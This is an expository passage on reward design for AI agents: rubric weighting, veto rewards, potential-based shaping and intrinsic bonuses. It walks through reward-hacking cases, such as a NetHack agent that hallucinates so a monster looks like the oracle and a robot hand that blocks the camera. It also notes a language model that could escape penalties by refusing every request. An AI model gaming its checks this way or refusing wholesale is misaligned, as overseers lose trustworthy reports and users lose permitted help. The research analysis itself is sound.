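Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also mixes the two. A language model compares two responses using a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the more ethical one. These comparisons train a reward model, which then trains the final model. Among their hybrid approaches, Tennant and colleagues place this method closest to the learned end because people can read the principles but can't easily tell how the model connects them with behaviour.

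A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt. A judge model decides whether a response satisfies each item, so the written standards remain part of the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which general principles guide a model that writes the items for each prompt. Developers can start with a principle such as respect for privacy and get a specific item about a person mentioned in the conversation.

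Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the verdicts with a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items about avoiding a common mistake, called pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9. A weighted sum like this is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

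Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A seven-billion-parameter model produced 16 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training with rubrics improved the model's result on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with training on overall ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

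In a smaller experiment, models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9%. When the machine-written rubrics were generated without an expert's reference answer, the score was only 32.0%. These scores measure the quality of medical answers, which includes some safety norms but mostly means correctness and completeness.

The version that did best overall gave the judge the whole rubric and had it produce a single rating from 1 to 10 without the formula, so the judge determined how much each item counted. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance if they want to know exactly what they are rewarding.

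### When task items outweigh a norm

Suppose a customer asks a courier company's assistant what happened to a parcel. The driver left it with a neighbour, and the delivery notes mention that the neighbour is at home all day recovering from an operation. Reply A gives all the practical information and mentions the operation. Reply B keeps the operation private but is curt and incomplete. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, they might score as follows:

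| Item | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the neighbour's house number | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to collect the parcel | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Apologises for the inconvenience | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Keeps the neighbour's health private | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Reply A gets the higher reward because the items for a collection time and an apology together carry more weight than the item for the neighbour's privacy. A third reply that satisfied all four items would score 1, more than either. But training can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so if none of its 16 attempts is that good, training may make replies like A more likely.

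The total also doesn't show which item failed. A reply that left out the house number but satisfied every other item would score 0.66, the same as reply B. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that summed points have this weakness in general, because different sets of verdicts can lead to the same reward.

Raising the privacy weight above 1.0 would fix this example, though a longer rubric could contain enough minor items to outweigh it again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that under weighted sums, models earned higher rubric scores while the appropriateness of their answers collapsed. Changing the weights, the judge or the training data didn't solve the problem, nor did making the answers 42% shorter. Combining the verdicts differently, without rewording the items, did affect the collapse in medicine and dialogue,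 and partly in science.

### Norm items as vetoes

A designer can instead multiply the rubric score by the verdict on each norm that must hold. *CARE* (2026) uses this formula for items meant to prevent reward hacking:

r_veto = r × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s is 1 if the response satisfies that item and 0 if it doesn't. If privacy is the only veto item in the courier example, reply A now scores 0.69 × 0 = 0 because it reveals the operation, however well it does on items such as the apology and collection time. Reply B keeps its 0.66.

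OpenAI used a similar product in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models, one that scores a response's helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and another that scores its safety s from 0 to 1 against a written policy. The reward is

r = h × s

A response with a severe or definite violation gets a safety score of 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good reward if the model explains why it refused and offers a useful alternative.

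Earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the request's apparent intention. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when Yuan and colleagues asked for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious words. In response to the first version, GPT-5 withheld the details, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

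They also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The product reward made responses safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and safety stayed about the same when the request was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. This is good evidence that a developer can put a written norm into the reward without teaching the model to refuse every borderline request.

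However, the product is a veto only when s is exactly 0. Suppose a fully helpful response commits a minor violation and gets a safety score of 0.6, while a perfectly safe alternative gets a helpfulness score of 0.5. The first earns a reward of 0.6 and the second 0.5, so the model learns to prefer the first. Yuan and colleagues intended penalties to vary with severity, which seems reasonable for borderline cases, but it means that greater helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation.

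*RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of agents that use tools. It scores the agent on several dimensions, and breaking a strict rule results in a penalty score on the relevant one. The reward is an average of these scores, with weights between 0 and 3, so high scores on other dimensions can outweigh the penalty. For example, if the agent gets a penalty of −1 on a dimension with weight 1 and a perfect 1 on another with weight 3, the total is (−1 + 3) / 4 = 0.5. To prevent this, breaking a strict rule has to override the whole reward.

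Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more damaging. The judge has to decide, for example, whether "he's always in at the moment" breaks the item about the neighbour's health. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), the judge is an eight-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that each item holds, and such estimates will sometimes be wrong. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the veto items that a response satisfies, and its errors are independent, a flawless response judged on ten such items has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of keeping its reward. In a weighted sum, each error would lower the score only a little.

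Finally, a veto can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all 16 responses to a prompt break the norm, they all score 0, and training can't favour the least bad one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that rescaling the scores within each group to spread them out could raise responses to full credit even though all of them failed an essential item. Developers probably do best to reserve vetoes for a few norms that a judge can check reliably and that the model already follows some of the time.

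## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Story bonuses, ethics shaping and rubric vetoes are meant to change which behaviour earns the most reward. The theory of reward shaping, by contrast, came from researchers who were content with the task reward and wanted agents to learn the task faster. But adding a reward that looked helpful could lead an agent to learn something else, as when one riding a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards can be added without changing the best policy.

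Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to the next state s′ then earns an added reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Roughly speaking, the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving to one with a lower potential. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal for the task reward plus F is also optimal for the task reward alone, and vice versa. This holds for any choice of potentials, including foolish ones.

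Klassen (2016) describes one of Ng and colleagues' tests in lecture slides. An agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one, losing 1 point per step, and 20% of its attempted moves went in a random direction. The potential of each square was minus the number of squares still to cover, divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward for the rest of the journey. Ng and colleagues found that potentials like this could substantially shorten learning.

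### Why the added rewards cancel

Over a whole episode, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because it collapses to its two ends. After N steps, only this remains:

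shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

The agent's actions don't affect the potential of the starting state. If the potential of the end state is 0, shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards 0 and the end term disappears, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Klassen points out that the shift is the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

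Suppose the parcel robot's designer tries to protect the flowers with a potential of −5 on each square of the flower bed and 0 everywhere else. The short route crosses three flower squares:

| Step | Task reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to first flower square | −1 | −5 |
| First to second flower square | −1 | 0 |
| Second to third flower square | −1 | 0 |
| Third flower square to door | 9 | +5 |
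| Total | 6 | 0 |

The robot loses 5 points when it enters the bed and gets them back when it leaves. The path earns no added reward, so the returns are still 6 and 3. Other potentials don't help, because both routes start at the gate and end at the door, so shaping adds the same total to each, the negative of the gate's potential. If that potential is 2, the returns become 4 and 1, and the short route still leads by 3.

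### The condition on end states

This argument depends on the potential being 0 wherever an episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states where it isn't. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. An agent choosing between them from a state with potential 0 compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, so it prefers the one with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

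Grześ had earlier proposed paying no added reward on the final step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have unequal potentials too. Setting the potential to 0 at the end works because the added reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. The rule also applies when a training program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. The state where it stops counts as an end state and has potential 0 in that episode, even if its potential is different in others.

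A designer could use this gap to add a norm. Suppose the state records whether the flowers are intact, and every state with trampled flowers has a potential of −5, including the state in which the robot has reached the door. The robot loses 5 points on entering the bed and never gets them back, so the short route's return falls to 1, below the path's 3. But this is an ordinary penalty of 5 for trampling, written as a potential. If the designer follows Grześ's rule and sets the final potential to 0, the robot gets the 5 points back on the last step, and the short route again has the higher return.

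The penalty also cancels out, gradually, if the episode runs forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 4.5 points when it steps into the bed, then gains 0.5 points on every later step while the flowers remain trampled. Discounted back to the moment of trampling, those gains add up to 4.5 points.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, that is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

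For undiscounted rewards, the reason is fairly simple. Suppose an added reward totals 1 point more on one route between two states than on another. In an environment where the agent's only choice is between these routes and the task reward favours the second by half a point, the added reward would reverse the agent's choice. To leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, its total must be the same on every route between any two states. The designer can then define Φ(s) as the total collected on the way from some fixed state to s, and the added reward for each step is the potential of the state it ends in minus the potential of the state it starts from.

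*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved both directions for games with several players, each of whom can have a separate potential. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so no potential-based reward can make cooperation an equilibrium. The deontological penalty that Tennant and colleagues used could discourage defection because no later reward cancelled it out.

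A designer who does know the environment can also use some shaping rewards that aren't potential-based. For example, a penalty of 0.5 for each flower square only lowers the short route's return to 4.5 in this garden, so the best policy stays the same. If the path took 5 steps instead of 7, it would earn 5, and the same penalty would change the best policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, defined this wider class for discounted rewards. A new reward R′ belongs to it if there is some function Ψ that gives each state a value, such that for every state s and action a

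E[R′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a was one of the best actions under the old reward. Ψ(s) acts as the value of the state under the new reward. The old best actions achieve it and all others fall short. This permits many rewards that the 1999 theorem doesn't cover, but all of them still send the robot through the flowers.

### What the guarantee means for a norm

Under the task reward, trampling the flowers is better than walking round them, and potential-based shaping preserves that ranking by design. Multiplying the potential by 100 makes no difference, because the robot loses 500 points on entering the bed and gets 500 back on leaving. If following a norm lowers the total task reward, no best policy will follow it, with or without the shaping.

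The theorem implies that potential-based shaping alone cannot require an agent to follow a norm, even when following it would not reduce the task reward. In Wu and Lin's milk-fetching scenario, the robot could choose among many equally short routes. With only potential-based shaping, all of these would remain equally good, whether or not they went over a quiet baby.

A designer who wants the agent to keep the norm must therefore change the best policy, which means giving up the guarantee. That loss matters because an agent can game a reward that doesn't cancel. But the guarantee only protects the best policy under the task reward, and for the parcel robot that policy breaks the norm. Preserving it is valuable only if the task reward already includes everything that matters.

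The designer can still combine the two kinds of reward by adding them in the right order. Suppose the designer first adds a penalty of 4 points for entering the bed, with no refund. The short route now earns 2 and the path 3. Adding a potential-based reward can then speed up learning, perhaps by rewarding progress along the path, and the theorem guarantees that the path remains the best route. The theorem doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, so the designer has to choose it another way.

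### Agents that don't reach the best policy

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but a real agent may never find one. Shaping also changes which actions look promising early in training, and therefore what the agent tries. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of the actions' values. An agent that starts with low estimates for stepping on flower beds will spend its early training elsewhere, and if training stops soon enough, it may still be using the path.

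The same thing can happen with an agent that doesn't plan far ahead. Suppose the flower squares again have a potential of −5, and the robot adds up only the rewards of its next two steps. Entering the bed totals −7 and taking the path totals −2, so the robot takes the path. If it can look four steps ahead, it also counts the +5 for leaving the bed and the delivery reward, and the short route is worth 6 again. This robot spares the flowers only because it is short-sighted, so improving its planning would make its conduct worse. The simulated bird that Sorg and colleagues studied also needed its extra reward only while it couldn't plan far enough, but better planning led it to do what the designer wanted.

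Shaping could be more useful for conventions. If everyone drives on the same side of the road, nobody gains by switching, whichever side it is. Potential-based shaping would preserve both equilibria but might influence which one a group of agents learns first. After that, the agents' own task rewards would be enough to maintain the convention.

How much potential-based shaping helps learning also varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the results were much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms. This makes the terms easier to tune, but it also means a designer can't strengthen a norm by scaling up its potential.

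### Bonuses that are taken back later

Potentials in the 1999 theorem depend only on the state, which excludes most intrinsic rewards. A curiosity bonus for a room depends on how often the agent has been there, so the same room earns a different bonus each time. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to include such bonuses, which they called potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step it receives, instead of a bonus, a charge of

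(F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …) / γᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of steps. Dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ makes up for the discounting of a charge that comes so late, so the discounted total of bonuses and charge is exactly 0. At any point in the episode, the agent owes a fixed amount for the bonuses it has already received, and any further bonus will cancel out. Its choice of action therefore can't affect the total. This requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent has yet to take, which rules out empowerment, the measure of influence that Amodei and colleagues considered, as a bonus.

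A bonus can still guide learning even when a penalty at the end of the episode always cancels it, because the agent notices the bonus at once but needs many episodes to connect it with the penalty. The large final penalty can also wrongly teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad. To prevent this, Forbes and colleagues made a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus.

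In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to generalised reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus, as long as it is taken back in full, exactly once, and never before the agent has received it. PBIM is the special case in which all bonuses are taken back at the end. They proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

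They tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The bonus shrinks with each visit to the same square, but an agent can still profit from turning left and right on the spot to collect a few more small bonuses before moving on. These are the results for the setting in which this happened most, using the normalised versions:

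| Bonus | Training steps until reliable success | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reached | 634.8 |
| Ordinary exploration bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, taken back after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, taken back after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent needed the bonus to learn the task at all, and taking the bonus back later made the agent train faster and take a more direct route. The guarantee also has limits in practice. The best policies were the same for the PBIM agent as for the GRM agents, but when training ended the PBIM agent was still taking 51.2 steps, about 13 more than they were. Without normalisation, PBIM never learned the task in this setting.

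In a second test, the agent walked along a cliff, losing 100 points if it fell. The problem was easy, so a curiosity bonus could only distract it. Without a bonus, the agent found the best 13-step route in about 500 episodes. With an ordinary curiosity bonus, it needed around 4,000 episodes to get similar rewards. With the normalised versions of PBIM and GRM, it learned about as quickly as with no bonus.

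Both methods would cancel rewards and penalties for a norm, just as they cancel a curiosity bonus. If the parcel robot loses 5 points for entering the flower bed, PBIM gives them back when it reaches the door. GRM with a one-step delay gives them back on the second flower square. Both methods would also cancel a bonus for using the path. The robot might well prefer the path temporarily during training, especially under PBIM, where the correction comes late.

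### Correcting only the bonuses that matter

The amount PBIM subtracts at the end of an episode can become very large when episodes are long. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ multiplies it by about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, because of this, the PBIM agent never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a curiosity bonus to find any. Even with its best delay, one step, GRM did significantly worse than the ordinary bonus.

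They also tested a method that gradually reduces the bonus to 0 by the middle of training. It did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus shrank and never recovered. An agent that still needs the bonus to find rewards can't easily do without it, even if the bonus isn't part of the final goal.

Their own method, ADOPS, estimates the agent's expected task reward and expected bonuses separately. It changes a bonus only where one of two conditions would otherwise fail, rather than taking every bonus back. An action that is worse for the task must remain worse once the bonuses are included, and actions that are equally good for the task must have equal expected bonuses. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow.

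In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS scored significantly higher than GRM, PBIM and the method with the fading bonus. A variant that introduced the corrections gradually, once the estimates were more reliable, also beat the ordinary curiosity bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). This is decent evidence from one difficult game. The proof that the best policies stay the same assumes accurate estimates, which a partly trained agent doesn't have.

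ADOPS would adjust a norm reward whenever it would change the robot's best choice. We can treat the robot's decision at the gate as a single choice between crossing the flower bed, worth 6, and taking the path, worth 3. If the designer offers a bonus of 5 for taking the path, the ideal version of ADOPS reduces the bonus to slightly less than 3, which keeps the path's total just below 6. If the designer instead sets a penalty of 5 for crossing the flower bed, that route falls to 1, and the path should be the better choice at 3. ADOPS then leaves the penalty in place but subtracts slightly more than 2 points for taking the path, so crossing the flower bed is still the better choice.

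## How added rewards are gamed

An added reward can change the best policy to one the designer never intended. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. With added rewards, it often happens because the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, change how long the episode lasts, or satisfy the measure of a norm without following the norm.

### Loops

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Riding a bicycle in a circle of the right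 size is also very stable, which further favoured circling.

The parcel robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose its designer pays a bonus of b for every step on the path. The short route across the flower bed still earns 6. The path earns 3 + 7b, which is more than 6 if b is above 3/7, or about 0.43. But each step costs only 1 point, so if b is above 1, the robot makes a profit on every step it takes along the path, in either direction. With a limit of 49 steps per episode, the returns are:

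| Bonus per step | Across the flower bed | Straight along the path | Pacing, then delivering on step 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.1 | −24.3 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7.9 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 34.5 |

With an added reward of 0.3, the robot tramples the flowers, and at 0.7 it does what the designer wanted. At 1.5 it walks up and down the path until time has almost run out and then delivers the parcel. It never touches a flower, so it follows the norm, but the customer waits seven times as long.

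The designer has to keep b between 3/7 and 1, and this range depends on the garden. The lower limit is the length of the detour divided by the length of the path, here 3/7. If the path took 40 steps instead of 7, the lower limit would rise to 36/40, or 0.9, while the upper limit would stay at 1. A single bonus that worked for gardens of every size would have to be just below the cost of a step.

Without a time limit, the outcome also depends on the discount factor, γ. One step from the door, with b at 1.5, the robot can finish for 10.5 points or pace forever for 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, which equals 0.5/(1 − γ). Pacing is worth more when γ is above about 0.952, so a robot that gives future rewards that much weight would never deliver the parcel.

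Potential-based shaping would prevent such loops, but it would also cancel the norm. A designer can instead reward each square only once, much as Story Shaping rewards only new triples, or reduce the bonus with every visit. If the bonus is divided by the cube of the number of visits, a second visit to the same square earns 1.5/8, or about 0.19, which is less than the penalty for the step. Even with either change, a robot in a garden with side paths would tour all of them before delivering, since every new square adds a net reward of 0.5. A single penalty for entering the bed is safer because it leaves the robot no bonus to collect.

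### Paying for compliance

Some norms depend on what has happened so far, such as a duty to reach the market before sunset. In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues introduced a way to attach rewards to such rules, which they called a restraining bolt after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and pairs it with a reward. Software turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the events of each step and moves between a few states. The agent can see the automaton's state as well as its own surroundings, so it can tell things such as whether it still has a duty to perform. The agent receives the reward at every step where the events so far satisfy the rule.

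Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance works badly for norms that apply only in some situations. The rule "always, if you are at a tree, do not take wood" is satisfied whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent earns a reward at almost every step and can collect more by prolonging the episode. In their experiments, agents extended their episodes and got stuck in cycles.

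They worked through a case in which a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to market. It earns 50 points for extracting each item and 100 for unloading it at the market, and the rule above forbids taking wood. The merchant starts in a square where bandits attack. It can fight its way out, or it can keep trying to escape, which never works and ends the episode after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50. Let r be the reward for each step of compliance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three policies they compared are worth:

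| Policy | From the task | From compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, take only the ore, go to market | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Fight, take the ore and the wood, go to market | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.14, and goes to market instead of staying with the bandits only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r achieves both. The best of the three policies is to take the wood if r is below about 73.6, and to stay and be attacked if r is above that.

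A lower discount factor would help, because the extra rewards for staying come late. At 0.8, any r between about 76 and 123 would make the obedient policy the best of the three. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that designers may already have tuned the discount factor to help the agent learn its main task.

Their remedy is to penalize violations instead. The rule becomes "at some point, the agent is at a tree and takes wood", and the agent loses r when that happens. Obeying is now worth 75.4, taking the wood 143.0 − 0.656r, and staying with the bandits −10.3. Obeying is therefore the best of the three for any penalty above 103.14, however large. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler kept the penalties for violations when they moved on to Pac-Man in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

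Even a penalty for violations needs careful design. Once an agent has entered a dangerous area, the statement "at some point, the agent enters a dangerous area" remains true for the rest of the episode. If the automaton kept penalizing the agent for this, the agent would lose the same points whether or not it entered a second dangerous area, so it would have no reason to avoid one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. In one test, their merchant had to pass through one dangerous area but could choose whether to enter another. With the reset, it stayed out of the second area, even though it would have found more resources there.

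### Ending the episode early

Penalties can have the opposite effect to bonuses for compliance, because an agent that expects to lose points can limit the loss by stopping. Suppose the parcel robot loses 5 points for entering the flower bed and another 0.5 for every step, because the neighbours dislike its noise. The short route is now worth 6 − 5 − 2 = −1, and the path is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. If the robot can end the episode by switching itself off at the gate, its best policy is to do so and score 0, although the designer didn't intend either penalty to prevent deliveries. Similarly, a language model can avoid losing points for harmful answers by refusing every request.

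The designer could penalize the robot for giving up. Any penalty above 0.5 would make it take the path again. But sometimes giving up is right, as it was in the scenarios of Unfinished-Bench. If workers have dug up the path, the robot can deliver the parcel only by crossing the flowers, which scores −1. A penalty above 1 would make it trample them. Only a penalty between 0.5 and 1 makes it deliver when the path is open and give up when it isn't, and any change to the other rewards would move those limits.

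### Motif and the imagined oracle

Sometimes an added reward teaches good behaviour when used alone but causes trouble when combined with the task reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found an example in NetHack, a difficult game in which a player explores a dungeon full of monsters. They wanted to give an agent some of the common sense that a language model has learned from human writing. NetHack suits this because 10% to 20% of its screens include a short message describing an event, such as "The door opens".

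Their method has three phases. In the first, Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, compares pairs of messages and chooses the one that suggests better play, or neither. It did this for 500,000 pairs. In the second, a smaller model learns a score r for each message, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

In the third stage, the agent plays the game and receives the score as an intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the task reward. The researchers set the lower half of the scores to 0 to reduce noise, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode. Without that division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The language model favoured finding armour and weapons, as most players would, but the agent had no action for using them.

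An agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also more often kept the unstated norm against killing the pet each player starts with, even though killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% (plus or minus about 25 percentage points) for the agent trained on Motif's reward.

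This protection was rather fragile. Messages about kicking a kitten scored among the lowest, but the method replaced low scores with 0, so the agent lost nothing for causing them. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer agents that engage in combat, the new reward encouraged attacks on the pet.

One task gave 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. An agent trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. With Motif's reward added, the agent earned the points about 30% of the time, but it almost never went below the first level. Instead, it survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which makes a player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster and waited without attacking. If it survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle,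 and the agent received the 50 points because the program checked only which character appeared to be next to it.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition: two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when combined. The term slightly understates the problem with the task reward, whose check for the oracle was faulty from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it wasn't good enough to find the fault. Motif's reward made the agent better at surviving, which enabled it to exploit the task reward. A designer can't assume that a task reward is sound just because earlier agents never exploited it, particularly when the added signal makes the agent more capable.

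The obvious repair, counting a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, worked: the agent still found the oracle in some games, though less often. Rewording the instructions to the language model, with nearly the same meaning, also led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. This second result is less reassuring, because nobody could have predicted from the two sets of instructions which one would lead to the trick.

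### When a reward can be hacked at all

The fault in the oracle task existed before any agent exploited it, so it is useful to ask whether a reward can be hacked, apart from whether an agent has yet done so. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take the true reward, which captures everything people want, and a proxy, which is the reward the agent actually receives. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

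J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that improves by the proxy can never get worse by the true reward. An unhackable proxy can still assign equal value to policies that differ in true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out is therefore safe only if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains. The parcel robot's reward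 fails this test if the flowers are worth more than the 3 points that the short cut saves.

The main result is that almost no proxies are unhackable once agents can act at random. Suppose the cleaning robot can toss a coin before each job. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only if the coin lands heads, has a true value and a proxy value of 0.5. The proxy that seemed safe now ranks the attic policy above the kitchen policy, even though its true value is lower.

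The general argument is similar. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same score. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. An agent could follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the score of this mixture passes through every possible value under each reward. Any other policy therefore has the same score as the mixture at some λ under the true reward, and at some λ under the proxy. If those two values of λ differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

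Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for the harder case of agents that choose their actions afresh in each state. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, and they are not all mixtures of the same two, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about mixtures, a minor correction to this second theorem. The paper also proves a related result about agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. Such a model can make a worse policy look better even if the reward is correct.

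This undermines the idea of writing a narrow reward for a task and trusting that it won't conflict with people's wider values. The narrow reward is a proxy for those values, so the pair will be hackable. A penalty for trampling flowers removes one disagreement, but others remain unless the final reward ranks every policy exactly as people would or ranks them all equally.

However, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a disagreement even if no agent would ever come across it in training. A robot learning to wash dishes won't accidentally discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little if its reward ranks solving climate change below a clean plate. The theorem also doesn't establish how often hacking happens or how much harm it does. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies in nine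 settings and saw hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse by the true reward than the reference policy. The definition is about whether full optimisation leaves people worse off than they were, which is probably what a designer most wants to know. It also suggests keeping the trained agent fairly close to its starting behaviour as a precaution.

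### Judges and tests

Many added rewards depend on how a moral classifier, a rubric or a person watching a screen scores the agent's behavior. The agent then learns to do whatever scores well. In an example that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

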